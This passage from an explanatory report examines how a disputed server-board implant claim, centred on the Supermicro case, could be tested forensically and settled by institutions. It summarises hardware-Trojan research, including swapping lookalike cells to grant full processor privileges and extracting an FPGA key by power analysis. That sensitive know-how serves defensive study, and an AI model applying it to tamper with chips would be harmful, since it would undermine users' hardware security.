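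A laboratory can help least with attribution. Hudson used standard parts that anyone can buy, and a careful agency would presumably do the same. An implant that contacts an internet address gives investigators a lead, but they need records from outside the board to learn who rented the address.

### Choosing a reference board

Another board of the same model and production run is the obvious reference because it should have the fewest innocent differences from the suspect board, but it is also the most likely to carry the same alteration. If attackers had altered the whole run, the two boards would match and comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

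An older board, or one from another factory, avoids that problem but introduces differences caused by ordinary revisions and substitute parts. Examiners therefore need both kinds of reference board, along with the design files. A part that is missing from the files but present on every board in the run suggests either a revision or seeding, and the maker's change notices should show which. A part found on the suspect board but not on others from the same run suggests a repair or interdiction. If someone had tampered with the design, the files, the reference boards and the suspect board would all match.

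All this depends on the cooperation of the maker, Supermicro, which holds the design files and change notices and has an interest in the result. Outsiders could still learn a lot by comparing enough boards with one another, because parts that appear on only a few would stand out.

### Methods that leave the board intact

Examiners should begin with the methods that do no damage, because opening a chip destroys evidence that someone else may want to check.

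Photographing a board and comparing it with a reference is cheap, and software can do much of the work. Bloomberg's story gave engineers an example of why it might be worth doing. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta et al., 2020) covers detecting and preventing implants added to boards in the supply chain, and *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) still cites it. Visual comparison reveals extra parts, missing parts, wrong markings and untidy solder. It misses anything under a chip or between the board's layers, and anything that looks right from outside. The alleged Supermicro chip was said to look like a signal conditioning coupler, so an inspector without a reference would mistake it for one.

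X-rays show the metal in a board, including copper tracks, solder joints and the fine wires inside a chip's package. A CT scan combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, so an examiner can look at one layer of the board at a time. A CT scan would be the natural way to test Mike Quinn's account of a chip built into the layers. It might also show a second piece of silicon hidden in a package, because the extra silicon would need metal connections. X-rays can also clear a suspect part, as they did with D'Antoine's inductor.

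X-rays are far less useful for checking the circuits on the silicon. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), X-ray scans sharp enough for that have so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and other non-destructive methods have limited resolution. An ordinary X-ray of a BMC can therefore show that it contains one piece of silicon with the usual wiring, but not whether that silicon is the right one.

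Electrical measurements can reveal a part that a camera cannot see. A board supplies its chips with power through a network of copper and small capacitors, and anything attached to this network slightly changes its response to a test signal. *PDNPulse* (2022) uses the power network to detect anomalies, and cites related work based on reflected signals, capacitance and power consumption. But no two healthy boards respond identically. Averaging 100 measurements cuts random noise to a tenth but does not reduce the real differences between boards, so an implant whose effect is smaller than those differences will go unnoticed. An anomalous measurement shows only that the board is unusual, and the examiner has to go back to the X-rays to find out why.

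Extracting the firmware and comparing it with the maker's version is more direct. Some differences will be innocent, because boards may keep settings and logs in the same chip, but examiners can account for each one. The comparison would reveal code that an intruder added after the maker released the firmware. If the maker's version already contained the malicious code, the two copies would match, and examiners would have to study what the code does.

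The comparison also misses an implant like Hudson's, which changes the firmware on its way to the BMC. Examiners can catch such a device by recording the signals that reach the BMC as the board starts up and comparing them with the contents of the memory chip. If the two differ, something in between is altering the data, and the examiners have much of the evidence they need to show what the part can do.

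Hudson's physical implant worked about once in 80 attempts, so examiners would have to record about 240 start-ups to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work. A better implant might never act in the laboratory if its makers had designed it to activate only on a particular date or network.

Network monitoring has the same limitation. Examiners can connect the board to a network they control and record everything it sends, preferably with separate equipment, since a compromised server might hide its own traffic. If the board contacts an unknown address, that is very suspicious. But the recording does not show which part of the board is responsible, and malware on the disk can produce the same traffic as an implanted chip. Finding no suspicious traffic is weaker evidence, for the reasons that made Apple's traffic scans inconclusive.

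### Opening the chip

An attacker could have changed the circuits inside one of the legitimate chips even if the board has no extra parts, the firmware matches and the X-rays look normal. Examiners have to open the chip to find out. They usually grind and etch away the material on one side, photograph the exposed silicon with an electron microscope and compare the images with the chip's design.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used four already manufactured chips that Moos had designed, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Such chips consist of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so one team altered the design files, which created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. It made ten changes per chip, 40 in all among 3.4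 million cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the people searching for the changes did not know what had changed or where.

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They found all 16 cells that were in the silicon where the altered design had only filler, the easier kind of change to see. They also found 21 of the 24 cells that differed in type from the design. The three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, where they found only half of the cells that differed in type.

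Their software also raised more than 500 false alarms, some caused by dust or debris on the chip. On the 28 nm chip it flagged 367 cells, of which seven had really changed. A clean copy of the same chip would have produced about 360 alarms. A report that software found hundreds of anomalies in a chip therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and is almost no evidence of a change until a person has looked at each anomaly. Checking 367 images is not much work, but missed changes are a more serious problem because nobody rechecks a cell that the software has passed.

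Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues tried a different method on the same images. They reduced each cell to a pattern of dots marking its vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers. To learn what each type of cell should look like, they lined up 50 copies and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. Then they checked whether any other type fitted the image better than the one named in the design. The table compares the two methods on the replaced cells.

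| Feature size | Cells on the chip | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method missed nothing but did badly on false alarms at 65 nm, where it mistook bright blemishes in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using it together with the older method, because the two tend to fail on different images.

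The result of 24 out of 24 came from replacements that the 2023 team had chosen at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells that have the same width and do different jobs, and found five pairs on the 28 nm chip with identical patterns of vias. Four of these consisted of an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each.

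They then showed how an attacker could use these lookalikes. They swapped two cells in a 28 nm version of the Ibex processor design and three in a 65 nm version. The swaps make the processor run every program with full privileges, so any program can read protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but the microscope images already include these types of cell, so they could tell that the change would be practically invisible.

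This result applies to one kind of image, and Dorschel and colleagues say that more elaborate microscopy might separate some of the pairs, at considerable cost. They also found that avoiding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm makes a chip only 0.013 per cent larger. That defence is useful for future chips, but it doesn't help someone examining a BMC made in 2014.

### Why an altered chip is the hardest case

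Besides dealing with lookalike cells, an examiner needs the chip's design, which belongs to the chip's maker and not to Supermicro, and has to assume that it is clean. Puschner and colleagues state that assumption openly and treat manufacturing and transport as the main threats. Checking the design is a separate problem. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted patterns resembling malicious circuits in industrial-scale designs. Representative state-of-the-art detection programs, which learn what suspicious connections look like, failed to find them.

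Running the chip and watching what it does is not a reliable substitute. A modern chip has far too many possible states to test them all, and an attacker can make the malicious circuit respond only to a rare sequence of inputs.

Imaging is also slow. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times from minutes to almost 31 days for a chip 1.5 millimetres square, depending on the microscope's settings. Puschner and colleagues spent about 36 hours imaging a little under one square millimetre of their 28 nm chip. At that rate, a chip of one square centimetre would take about five months. Better microscopes would shorten this, but a server board carries many chips, so examiners would have to choose which ones to image.

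The examination also destroys the chip. If a laboratory opens the BMC from the only suspect board and reports a malicious circuit, nobody else can repeat the work on that chip, so it is important to agree beforehand how to record and share the evidence. Opening a different BMC from the same batch is a poor substitute if the attackers altered only a few.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes the cheaper alternative of measuring properties such as a chip's leakage current and timing and looking for statistical outliers. Examiners can use these measurements to sort a large batch and choose which chip to open. The method is less promising for detecting a swap of two cells in more than a million, because the effect would have to stand out from the normal variation between chips.

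So an attacker who can alter the silicon has a large advantage, and an examiner who finds nothing has ruled out much less than it might seem. That does not mean anyone did this to Supermicro boards. The reports did not allege it, and someone able to alter a BMC's silicon would have had little reason to add a visible chip beside it.

### The ProASIC3 chip: a test facility or a back door?

The NSA's engineers could tell what the Moscow bugs were for, but the purpose of a strange function inside a chip is often unclear. Manufacturers routinely build in undocumented functions for testing, and these can give anyone who knows about them a great deal of control. In two disputes, people agreed on what a chip did but disagreed about how to interpret it.

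The first began with the ProASIC3, a chip made by the American company Actel, which Microsemi later bought. It is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which means that customers load their own circuit designs onto it. Those designs can be valuable or secret, and ProASIC3 chips went into military and industrial equipment. Actel assured customers that nobody could read a design back out of the chip.

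Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported finding a backdoor in an Actel chip. They started with the test port, which engineers use to program and check the chip, and learned the normal commands by studying files from Actel's software. They then sent the chip every command they could and measured how much data each one accepted. They found many undocumented commands, including one that required a 128-bit key.

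To find the key, they measured tiny changes in the chip's power consumption as it checked their guesses. They calculated that ordinary equipment would reveal a correct guess only after 32 consecutive bits matched. Trying all 4.3 billion combinations of 32 bits, at about 15 seconds each, would have taken roughly 2,000 years. With their more sensitive equipment, they found the key in about a day. They could then use it to read the customer's design and rewrite locked memory.

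In Skorobogatov and Woods's view, a test command is a back door, rather than an ordinary undocumented command, if it gives access to the customer's design when the chip is supposed to prevent that. They also argued that this one was not an accident, because they had found traces of it in the design software Actel gave to customers and the same feature in other Actel products.

An early draft leaked in May 2012, and stories spread that Chinese manufacturers had planted back doors in American military chips. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quoted a passage in which the researchers described an American military chip "manufactured in China" and a back door "inserted by the manufacturer". A reader could easily conclude from the two phrases that a Chinese factory had inserted the back door. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security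 Research*, insists that he and Woods never blamed China. The mentions of the feature in Actel's software are also evidence against sabotage in a foreign factory, since a saboteur would have had no reason, and probably no opportunity, to put them there.

Microsemi replied that the researchers had described a "privileged internal test facility" for factory testing and failure analysis, and that it was disabled in all shipped devices, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. SecurityWeek asked what sort of device the researchers had been testing. In a statement quoted by Evertiq, the researchers answered that customers had to set a special fuse to protect the feature with their own passcode as well as the key, and that Actel did not tell customers this.

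The blog Errata Security (2012) criticised both sides. It called Microsemi's response dishonest for ignoring the main point, that the researchers had read out data that was supposed to be unreadable. But it also suggested that the researchers might simply have broken into a higher security level that customers didn't know existed, which could explain both the "backdoor" and Microsemi's denial of one. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the "backdoor" was the factory test interface.

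If that is right, the two sides were largely describing the same thing. In terms of the six findings, the capability was real and was also present in other chips. The harmless explanation was also true, at least of why the feature existed. But a test feature with an honest purpose can still expose a customer's secrets, so an examiner's report should cover a feature's purpose and its effects separately. Much of the argument was about the word "backdoor", which combined the two.

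### The ESP32: from "backdoor" to "hidden feature"

Thirteen years later, a similar dispute shifted within days. The ESP32, a chip from the Chinese company Espressif, connects household gadgets to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It costs about €2, and Espressif reported in 2023 that it had sold a billion of them. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that the chip had a "backdoor" that could let attackers impersonate devices and permanently infect phones, smart locks and medical equipment.

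The finding behind the announcement was much narrower. Tarlogic's *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases* lists 29 undocumented commands, which its researchers found by analysing code that Espressif had published for developers. Some of the commands read or write the chip's memory, and one changes the address by which other Bluetooth devices recognise it. The press release called this a back door, although the researchers' conference talk had not, according to All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove 'Debug Commands' Anyway*. On 9 March Tarlogic added a note saying that "hidden feature" was more appropriate.

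Espressif (2025) replied the next day that these were debugging commands, that having private ones was "not an uncommon practice", and that nobody could trigger them by Bluetooth or over the internet. Nobody disputed that the commands existed, but their significance depended on who could send them.

Jain (2025), in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, sets out Espressif's technical case. In most products, the ESP32 runs the whole application, including the software that sends commands to the Bluetooth radio. Anyone who can send the undocumented commands is therefore already running code with full control of the chip, and gains nothing from them. In a less common arrangement, the ESP32 serves as a Bluetooth adapter for a separate computer and executes whatever commands that computer sends. An attacker who had taken over the computer could use the undocumented commands against the chip.

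Tarlogic's technical article concentrates on that second arrangement and describes serious attacks. An attacker could rewrite the chip's code while it runs and make it accept further instructions by radio. On chips without Espressif's newer start-up protection, the changes could survive a restart. But the attacker needs a way in before gaining this remote control, which is why Jain describes the commands as useful only for a second stage.

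A claim about what an implant can do, such as write to memory, is incomplete until the examiner has said who can make it do so, from where, and what access they need beforehand. An unexplained chip on a server board would support Bloomberg's account if it responds to a command from the internet, but would look much more like a debugging aid if it responds only to an engineer with a cable attached to the board.

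The correction did not satisfy one commenter on Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025), who argued that a hidden feature starts to act much like a back door if it can defeat the chip's memory protection and extract secret keys. MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), the entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, does not use the term "back door" and classifies the commands as "Hidden Functionality". That is probably the best description, because it can be checked without knowing anyone's intentions.

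In practice, the dispute ended with a repair. Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (22 May 2025) announced both software that disables the debugging commands and documentation for Espressif's other private commands. The ProASIC3 feature that Skorobogatov and Woods described could not be repaired this way, because it was part of the silicon and only a new chip design could remove it.

Both disputes were also easier to investigate than an implant would be. The makers had put the features in every chip of the type, so a doubter could buy one and repeat the work without trusting the accuser's sample. If only a few server boards had been altered, examiners would have much more trouble agreeing on where a board had been than on what the suspect part was for. They could probably agree on its purpose fairly quickly, because factory testing doesn't require a part that rewrites BMC firmware as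 the firmware leaves the memory chip.

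## Who could settle a disputed implant claim?

To settle a claim about a particular board, someone has to obtain the board, compare it with the design and publish the result. Nobody in the Supermicro dispute could do all three. The table shows roughly what each candidate would contribute to a similar case.

| Candidate | Access to suspect boards | Access to design files | Technical skill | Legal power | Interest in the answer | Freedom to publish |
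|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Old stock and returned boards | Full | High for its own products | Contracts with its factories | Very high: sales and share price | Free, but likely to be selective |
| Customer | Best, since it owns the machines | Little or none | High at the largest firms | Rights under its purchase contract | High: its own customers' trust | Limited by contracts and legal risk |
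| News organisation | Only what a source lends | None | Has to hire it | None | High: its reputation | High, but must protect sources |
| Intelligence and police agencies | Seizure, or a willing owner | By request or court order | Very high | Warrants and secrecy orders | Mixed: they may use similar methods | Very low |
| Legislature | By subpoena | By subpoena | Low | Testimony under oath | Political | High, except for classified facts |
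| Court | By order, once someone sues | By order | Relies on experts | Highest | Low | Public judgments, often with sealed evidence |
| Independent laboratory | Only what someone sends | Only if the supplier agrees | High | None | Low, though a discovery brings attention | High, unless a client's contract forbids it |

### Why the best-placed parties say least

People usually get access to a suspect board by owning it, working for its owner or using secret legal authority, and each of these gives them a reason to keep quiet. Outsiders, who don't have these reasons, have no board to examine.

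Because a telecommunications company was his client, Yossi Appleboum could examine its servers but couldn't name it. MacTrast reported that AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint all denied being affected. Readers had no way to tell whether the client was another company, one of the four had given a wrong answer, or Appleboum had mistaken an ordinary part for an implant.

Supermicro was free to talk, but it had so much at stake that a clean result from its own engineers would have persuaded few people. Two weeks after the first story, Supermicro (2018) asked customers to appreciate "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen". This was fair, since no company can show that every board it ever sold is clean. But Supermicro could have given the design files for one model to an outside laboratory, so that someone with no stake in the result could examine that model.

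An agency such as the NSA has the engineers to examine the suspect boards, and it can obtain the boards with the FBI's help. But officials who publish a classified file commit a crime, and the NSA has planted implants in other people's equipment, so it has its own reasons to control what the public learns about detecting implants.

Bloomberg was the freest to publish but had the least material to examine, and it had an interest in its own story being right. It said in a statement quoted by Business Insider, "Our reporters and editors thoroughly vet every story before publication." Daring Fireball's *The Talk Show* (2023) complained five years after the report that Bloomberg had neither produced evidence nor retracted the story.

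### What Congress asked

Senators sent four sets of letters within two weeks of Bloomberg's October 2018 story. John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Apple, Amazon and Supermicro to brief his staff by 12 October, according to The Hill's *GOP senator wants Apple, Amazon to give briefing*. Apple (2018) offered a briefing that week in a letter to the commerce committees and complained that Bloomberg had supplied only "vague secondhand accounts" of the chips. Staff briefings are private, and the committee is not known to have published anything about them.

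Marco Rubio and Richard Blumenthal asked Supermicro in writing whether it had ever found tampering, whether it had investigated its supply chain, and whether the Chinese government had ever requested its confidential security information, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers press Super Micro for answers on hacking concerns*. Engadget's *Senators demand answers over Chinese 'spy chip' fears* (2018) adds that they wanted the results of any investigation and gave the company until 17 October.

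Supermicro answered the senators on the day of the deadline. Dennis (2018), in *Super Micro Tells Senators No Evidence of Chinese Hardware Hack*, quotes company executive Perry Hayes as writing that Supermicro had "seen no evidence of any unauthorized components" and that no agency or customer had reported any. Supermicro had given the press the same denial, with the same limits. The senators also asked for results too early, because Supermicro commissioned the Nardello audit only that month.

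Senators Catherine Cortez Masto, Edward Markey and Sherrod Brown wrote to President Trump instead, which was a better choice because the government could open its own servers without a company's permission. Their letter, reproduced in *Cortez Masto, Markey, Brown Demand Answers from Administration* (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, 2018), asked whether the CIA and the Defense Department still used Supermicro equipment and what anyone had done to check it for illicit chips. The senators wanted a reply by 2 November, but no public answer is known.

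Ron Johnson and Claire McCaskill, who led the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the FBI and DHS for a classified briefing. Churchill reported in *US senators demand probe into China’s alleged hacking* that the agencies were processing the request and had not yet briefed the committee. A briefing might have settled the question for the senators, but they could not have told the public what they heard.

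The Washington Free Beacon's *Senate Panel to Probe Cyber Vulnerabilities to U.S. Supply Chain* reported plans for a broader committee inquiry, but no committee is known to have published a finding about a Supermicro board. All these letters were requests, but a committee can also issue legally binding subpoenas. It could have subpoenaed either the outside assessment of Elemental or Amazon's alleged photographs and X-rays, but there is no sign that any committee tried.

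### The lawsuit that nobody filed

In December 2018 Supermicro was "still reviewing its legal options", Menn reported, but it is not known to have sued Bloomberg.

None of the following court cases about Supermicro requires a judge to decide what was on a board in 2015. Investors sued the company in February 2018, eight months before the implant story, alleging in a *Class Action Complaint* (2018) that it had recorded revenue improperly. The law firm Robbins Geller reports that a judge let much the same accusation proceed in another case in March 2021. A 2024 suit listed by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse also concerns financial statements, and a 2026 investor suit concerns alleged export violations. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that a Supermicro co-founder is due to stand trial next year on smuggling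 charges.

A defamation suit could have produced much better evidence through discovery, the pretrial stage in American courts when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other and subpoena outsiders. Supermicro could have sought the Elemental assessment from AWS, along with the shipping records for the servers sent to Ontario. It could have asked Apple for its 2015 and 2016 emails about Supermicro. Bloomberg could have demanded Supermicro's design files, change notices and repair logs.

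The Elemental assessment would probably have been the most useful of these. AWS and one of Bloomberg's sources gave conflicting accounts of what the assessors had found. If both meant the same document, a judge could have quickly learned which account was right by reading it. But the judge might have needed the servers themselves to find out whether the assessors had missed something.

Discovery has limits. California, where Supermicro is based, protects journalists who refuse to name their sources. The federal government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Companies often persuade judges to seal commercial documents, and many cases settle before trial, so the public might never have seen the assessment.

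The court might also have decided the case without ruling on whether the boards contained implants. In the United States, a company suing over a story of public concern generally has to prove that the story is false. If the court treats the company as a public figure, the company must also prove that the publisher knew the story was false or had serious doubts about it. Bloomberg could have won on that last point even if no board had an implant, because its reporters believed their sources.

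Supermicro had good reasons not to sue even if the story was false. It was struggling with its accounts, having announced in August 2017 that its annual report would be late, and a suit would have let Bloomberg's lawyers search its records. Apple and Amazon had a weaker case because they were the story's supposed victims. The absence of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the story was true.

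### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain tried to solve the access problem by having a supplier pay for its own examiners and letting the government supervise them. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to study the Chinese company's equipment before and after British telephone networks installed it. Huawei owns the centre, but the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chairs its oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

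According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre had 39 staff, who generally needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. They could request hardware and source code (the human-readable form of a program) from Huawei. In 2020 they produced 30 reports, and the NCSC rated their expertise as world class.

The centre could also publish bad news about its owner. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board offered "only limited assurance", in a passage quoted by Commsrisk. According to Li and Soo, it repeated that judgement in 2019 but ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects; its main complaint was sloppy engineering.

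The board was cautious partly because the centre could not always show that the software it had studied was the software running in British networks. Its staff read source code, but a network runs the compiled version, called a binary. To connect the two, someone has to compile the source code again and check that the result matches the installed binary. Without a match, an examiner could read every line of the source code and still miss malicious code added before installation. By the end of 2020 Huawei had supplied eight product builds that met this test, and it promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain.

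The same difficulty is worse for hardware, because checking that one board matches its design gives little evidence about the next. The centre asked Huawei for the hardware it tested, so Huawei knew which units the examiners would get. This matters more for an implant in a small batch than for a design flaw, which every unit shares. Anyone looking for an implant should take boards from customers' racks without telling the supplier which ones.

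The 2021 report also describes weaknesses in the centre's independence. Six of nine hardware requests arrived late that year, although the board thought the delays had done no harm. A contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Ernst & Young audited whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre, but the board had agreed that the audit would not assess the quality of the centre's technical work. The favourable result therefore could not show whether the centre would have found an implant.

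Supermicro's customers could copy the useful part of this arrangement, in which the supplier provides design files and money while someone else chooses the samples and controls publication. A permanent centre makes sense for a supplier whose equipment runs much of a country's telephone network, but it would be an expensive way to investigate a few boards.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. It often has to report on samples to governments that accuse each other of lying, and its rules are based on the assumption that each side will doubt the other's laboratory.

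The main safeguard is the split sample, in which one item or batch is divided among laboratories that examine it separately. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes dividing a sample into eight portions. The inspected country receives one, which it can test if it disputes the result. The inspectors use two on site, and the other five are available for outside laboratories.

The treaty's rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, let inspectors choose which items to inspect. At least two laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the OPCW must report their equipment and methods. Inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations to the report, and the inspected country can attach comments. But the report is confidential, so it would be a poor way to settle a public dispute.

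OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that laboratories need formal accreditation to qualify for the work and must pass regular tests covering chain of custody as well as chemistry. The OPCW can suspend a laboratory that fails.

It also sends the laboratories control samples without telling them what the samples contain. These controls show whether a laboratory can find what is in a sample without reporting things that are not. In 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, the OPCW put 3Q, an ingredient of the incapacitating agent BZ, into a control sample. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), two laboratories correctly reported it.

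Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then presented the BZ result as a finding about Salisbury. He said that BZ had been in Western arsenals and that Russia had never developed it. The OPCW's director-general replied that 3Q had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW team in Salisbury", as CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent* reported. But the OPCW protects its laboratories' identities by not sharing their full reports, even with member governments, so readers who distrusted him had no document to check. An examiner of server boards could avoid this problem by announcing beforehand that some of the boards are controls and publishing afterwards which ones they were.

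The OPCW's method is harder to apply to circuit boards. A chemist can divide a well-mixed liquid into practically identical portions, but cutting a board into eight pieces stops it from working. Examiners can give each laboratory a copy of the firmware. They can also share out a batch of similar boards, but they must allow for the fact that only some may be altered. If there is only one board, the laboratories have to examine it in turn and leave any destructive work until last.

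No treaty obliges Supermicro or its customers to admit inspectors. Even under a treaty, governments have kept some control over inspections. When the US Senate approved the chemical weapons ban, it added a condition that no sample taken on American soil may leave the country for analysis. Companies sometimes protect trade secrets by making inspectors use a restricted mode of analysis, which limits what they can identify. Supermicro might make similar demands about its design files.

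### RAND's body without governments

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND that Microsoft paid for, proposed an international consortium to investigate major cyberattacks and say publicly who was responsible. It noted that governments often blame an attacker but refuse to show the evidence. Readers of Bloomberg's reporting had much the same problem with its official sources.

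The consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations, and no government representatives. Small teams would analyse the evidence separately before trying to agree. If they could not agree, the consortium would record majority and minority opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. It would state its confidence in each conclusion, let the parties respond before publication, and leave any punishment to others.

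Victims would have to ask for an investigation. Davis and colleagues chose this rule to protect victims' privacy and because much of the evidence is in victims' own systems. The rule would probably have stopped the Supermicro case, because Apple and Amazon denied that they were victims. The consortium would have some discretion over who counts as a victim, so Supermicro might have qualified as the maker of the allegedly altered boards. It could have supplied design files, but probably not the particular machines that Bloomberg's sources had in mind.

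Davis and colleagues concede that the consortium could not settle some cases without government intelligence, and they leave its funding unresolved. Their examples of possible members include Microsoft, Huawei and the security firm Kaspersky, any of which could have a commercial interest in a particular answer. A broad membership would reduce that problem but not remove it. The Mercatus Center's later paper, *Cyber Attrition*, still called for new institutions to do this work.

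The proposal is more useful as a guide to publishing evidence. Davis and colleagues point to the Dutch-led inquiry into the missile attack on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which published technical evidence that the research group Bellingcat could then check and refine using public sources. Russia denied the findings, but most other observers accepted them. An investigation doesn't need the accused party's agreement if it publishes enough evidence for everyone else to check.

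### A workable procedure

An owner with a suspect board would not need a treaty or a permanent institution. Two competent laboratories, a supplier willing to share its files and a custodian whom both sides trust could follow a procedure like this one:

1. The owner photographs the board in its server, notes the serial number and purchase history, and seals it in a numbered tamper-evident bag. The supplier may send a witness.
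2. The custodian stores the board and keeps the chain of custody. Everyone who takes the board signs for it, as on the form in UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office.
3. The custodian collects reference boards from the same production run and from other runs. An outside engineer adds harmless extra parts to some of them as blinded controls.
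4. The custodian numbers all the boards, writes down which is which, and publishes a digital fingerprint of that key so that nobody can change it later.
5. Each laboratory examines the whole set without damaging it, lists every difference it finds, and submits its report before seeing the other's.
6. The supplier gets a fixed period to explain the differences from its change notices and repair records.
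7. The laboratories open chips only if the question is still unresolved. If several boards carry the same part, each laboratory opens one and the custodian keeps another sealed.
8. The custodian publishes the photographs, X-rays, methods, disagreements and key, along with the supplier's comments.

The blinded controls measure how good the laboratories are. A laboratory that misses half of all added parts still has a one-in-eight chance of finding all three if three are planted, but only a one-in-64 chance of finding all six if six are planted. The untouched boards matter just as much, because they show how often the laboratory raises a false alarm. All the boards should have had similar use, because otherwise the examiners may recognise the suspect board from the dust on it.

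A second laboratory's report can greatly strengthen the evidence. If each laboratory correctly reports an implant on 90 per cent of altered boards and wrongly reports one on 5 per cent of clean boards, a positive report from one has a likelihood ratio of 18. If their errors are independent, positive reports from both have a combined ratio of 18 × 18, or 324. But if Supermicro gave both the same outdated drawing, both could mistake the same late design change for an implant, and the second report would add very little. The procedure therefore includes real reference boards as well as files.

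Blinding doesn't stop engineers who have read about a chip the size of a grain of rice from looking for one. Asking them to list every difference, whether or not it seems suspicious, makes them less tempted to stop at the first likely candidate.

If both laboratories found nothing on a board, that would rule out only the alterations their methods can detect, and only on that board, not the rest of the batch. The procedure also can't begin until somebody produces a board, as Rob Joyce of the NSA had asked people to do.

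### Publishing one identifying feature

Someone who has seen an altered board but cannot hand it over could still publish enough detail for other people to find one. For an added chip, they would need to give the board's model and revision, the chip's exact position, and a picture of the same spot on a clean board. For malicious firmware, a digital fingerprint of the file would be enough, and administrators could check thousands of machines for it with a short program.

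If 50 altered boards remain in use and each has a one-in-ten chance of being checked by its owner, the probability that at least one turns up is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 per cent. With ten boards it is still 65 per cent. Any matches would also come from owners who had no connection with the accuser. If thousands of owners looked and found nothing, it would be hard to believe that attackers had altered that model in bulk.

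The feature has to be distinctive. Bloomberg's description of the chip was of little use to owners because many boards contain ordinary parts that match it. Publishing the photographs and X-rays that one of its sources had reportedly seen might have exposed whoever leaked them, but a written description of the chip's position would have been safer.

The American security firm Mandiant did something similar for ordinary hacking in 2013. Davis and colleagues recount that it published more than 3,000 indicators, including internet addresses and fingerprints of malware, when it linked a hacking group to a Chinese army unit. Mandiant acknowledged that publishing the indicators would shorten their useful life, since the hackers could change them. A soldered chip would remain a useful indicator for longer, because its operators could order it to go silent but couldn't remove it from somebody else's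 server.

An intelligence agency might still prefer secrecy. While the attackers think that nobody has noticed the chip, the agency can watch where it sends data, identify other victims and perhaps feed it false information. A published picture would alert the attackers and help them design a replacement. It might also reveal how the agency found the chip, which could endanger an informant in a factory. But secrecy leaves the owners running compromised machines without knowing it.

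That trade-off changes with time. Bloomberg's first story would already have alerted any attackers, and server designs have changed since 2015, so a picture of the chip would reveal far less today than it would have then. An agency could still have an informant or a detection method to protect, but it would have much less reason to withhold the model number of an obsolete board and the chip's location on it.

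## What do the disputes over altered AI chips and servers since 2025 add?

The accused were American in two disputes that began in the summer of 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the chip designer Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, an AI chip made for Chinese customers. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American agents had hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers, some of them made by Supermicro. The regulator published no technical evidence, although the H20 is mass-produced and any well-equipped laboratory could test it. Reuters had better-placed sources, but no official is known to have confirmed their account.

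### What the Chinese regulator offered

Nvidia designed the H20, a graphics processing unit (GPU), to stay within American export limits. GPUs do most of the computing for AI. Deutsche Welle (2025) reported that the US government had stopped H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again in July, shortly before the summons.

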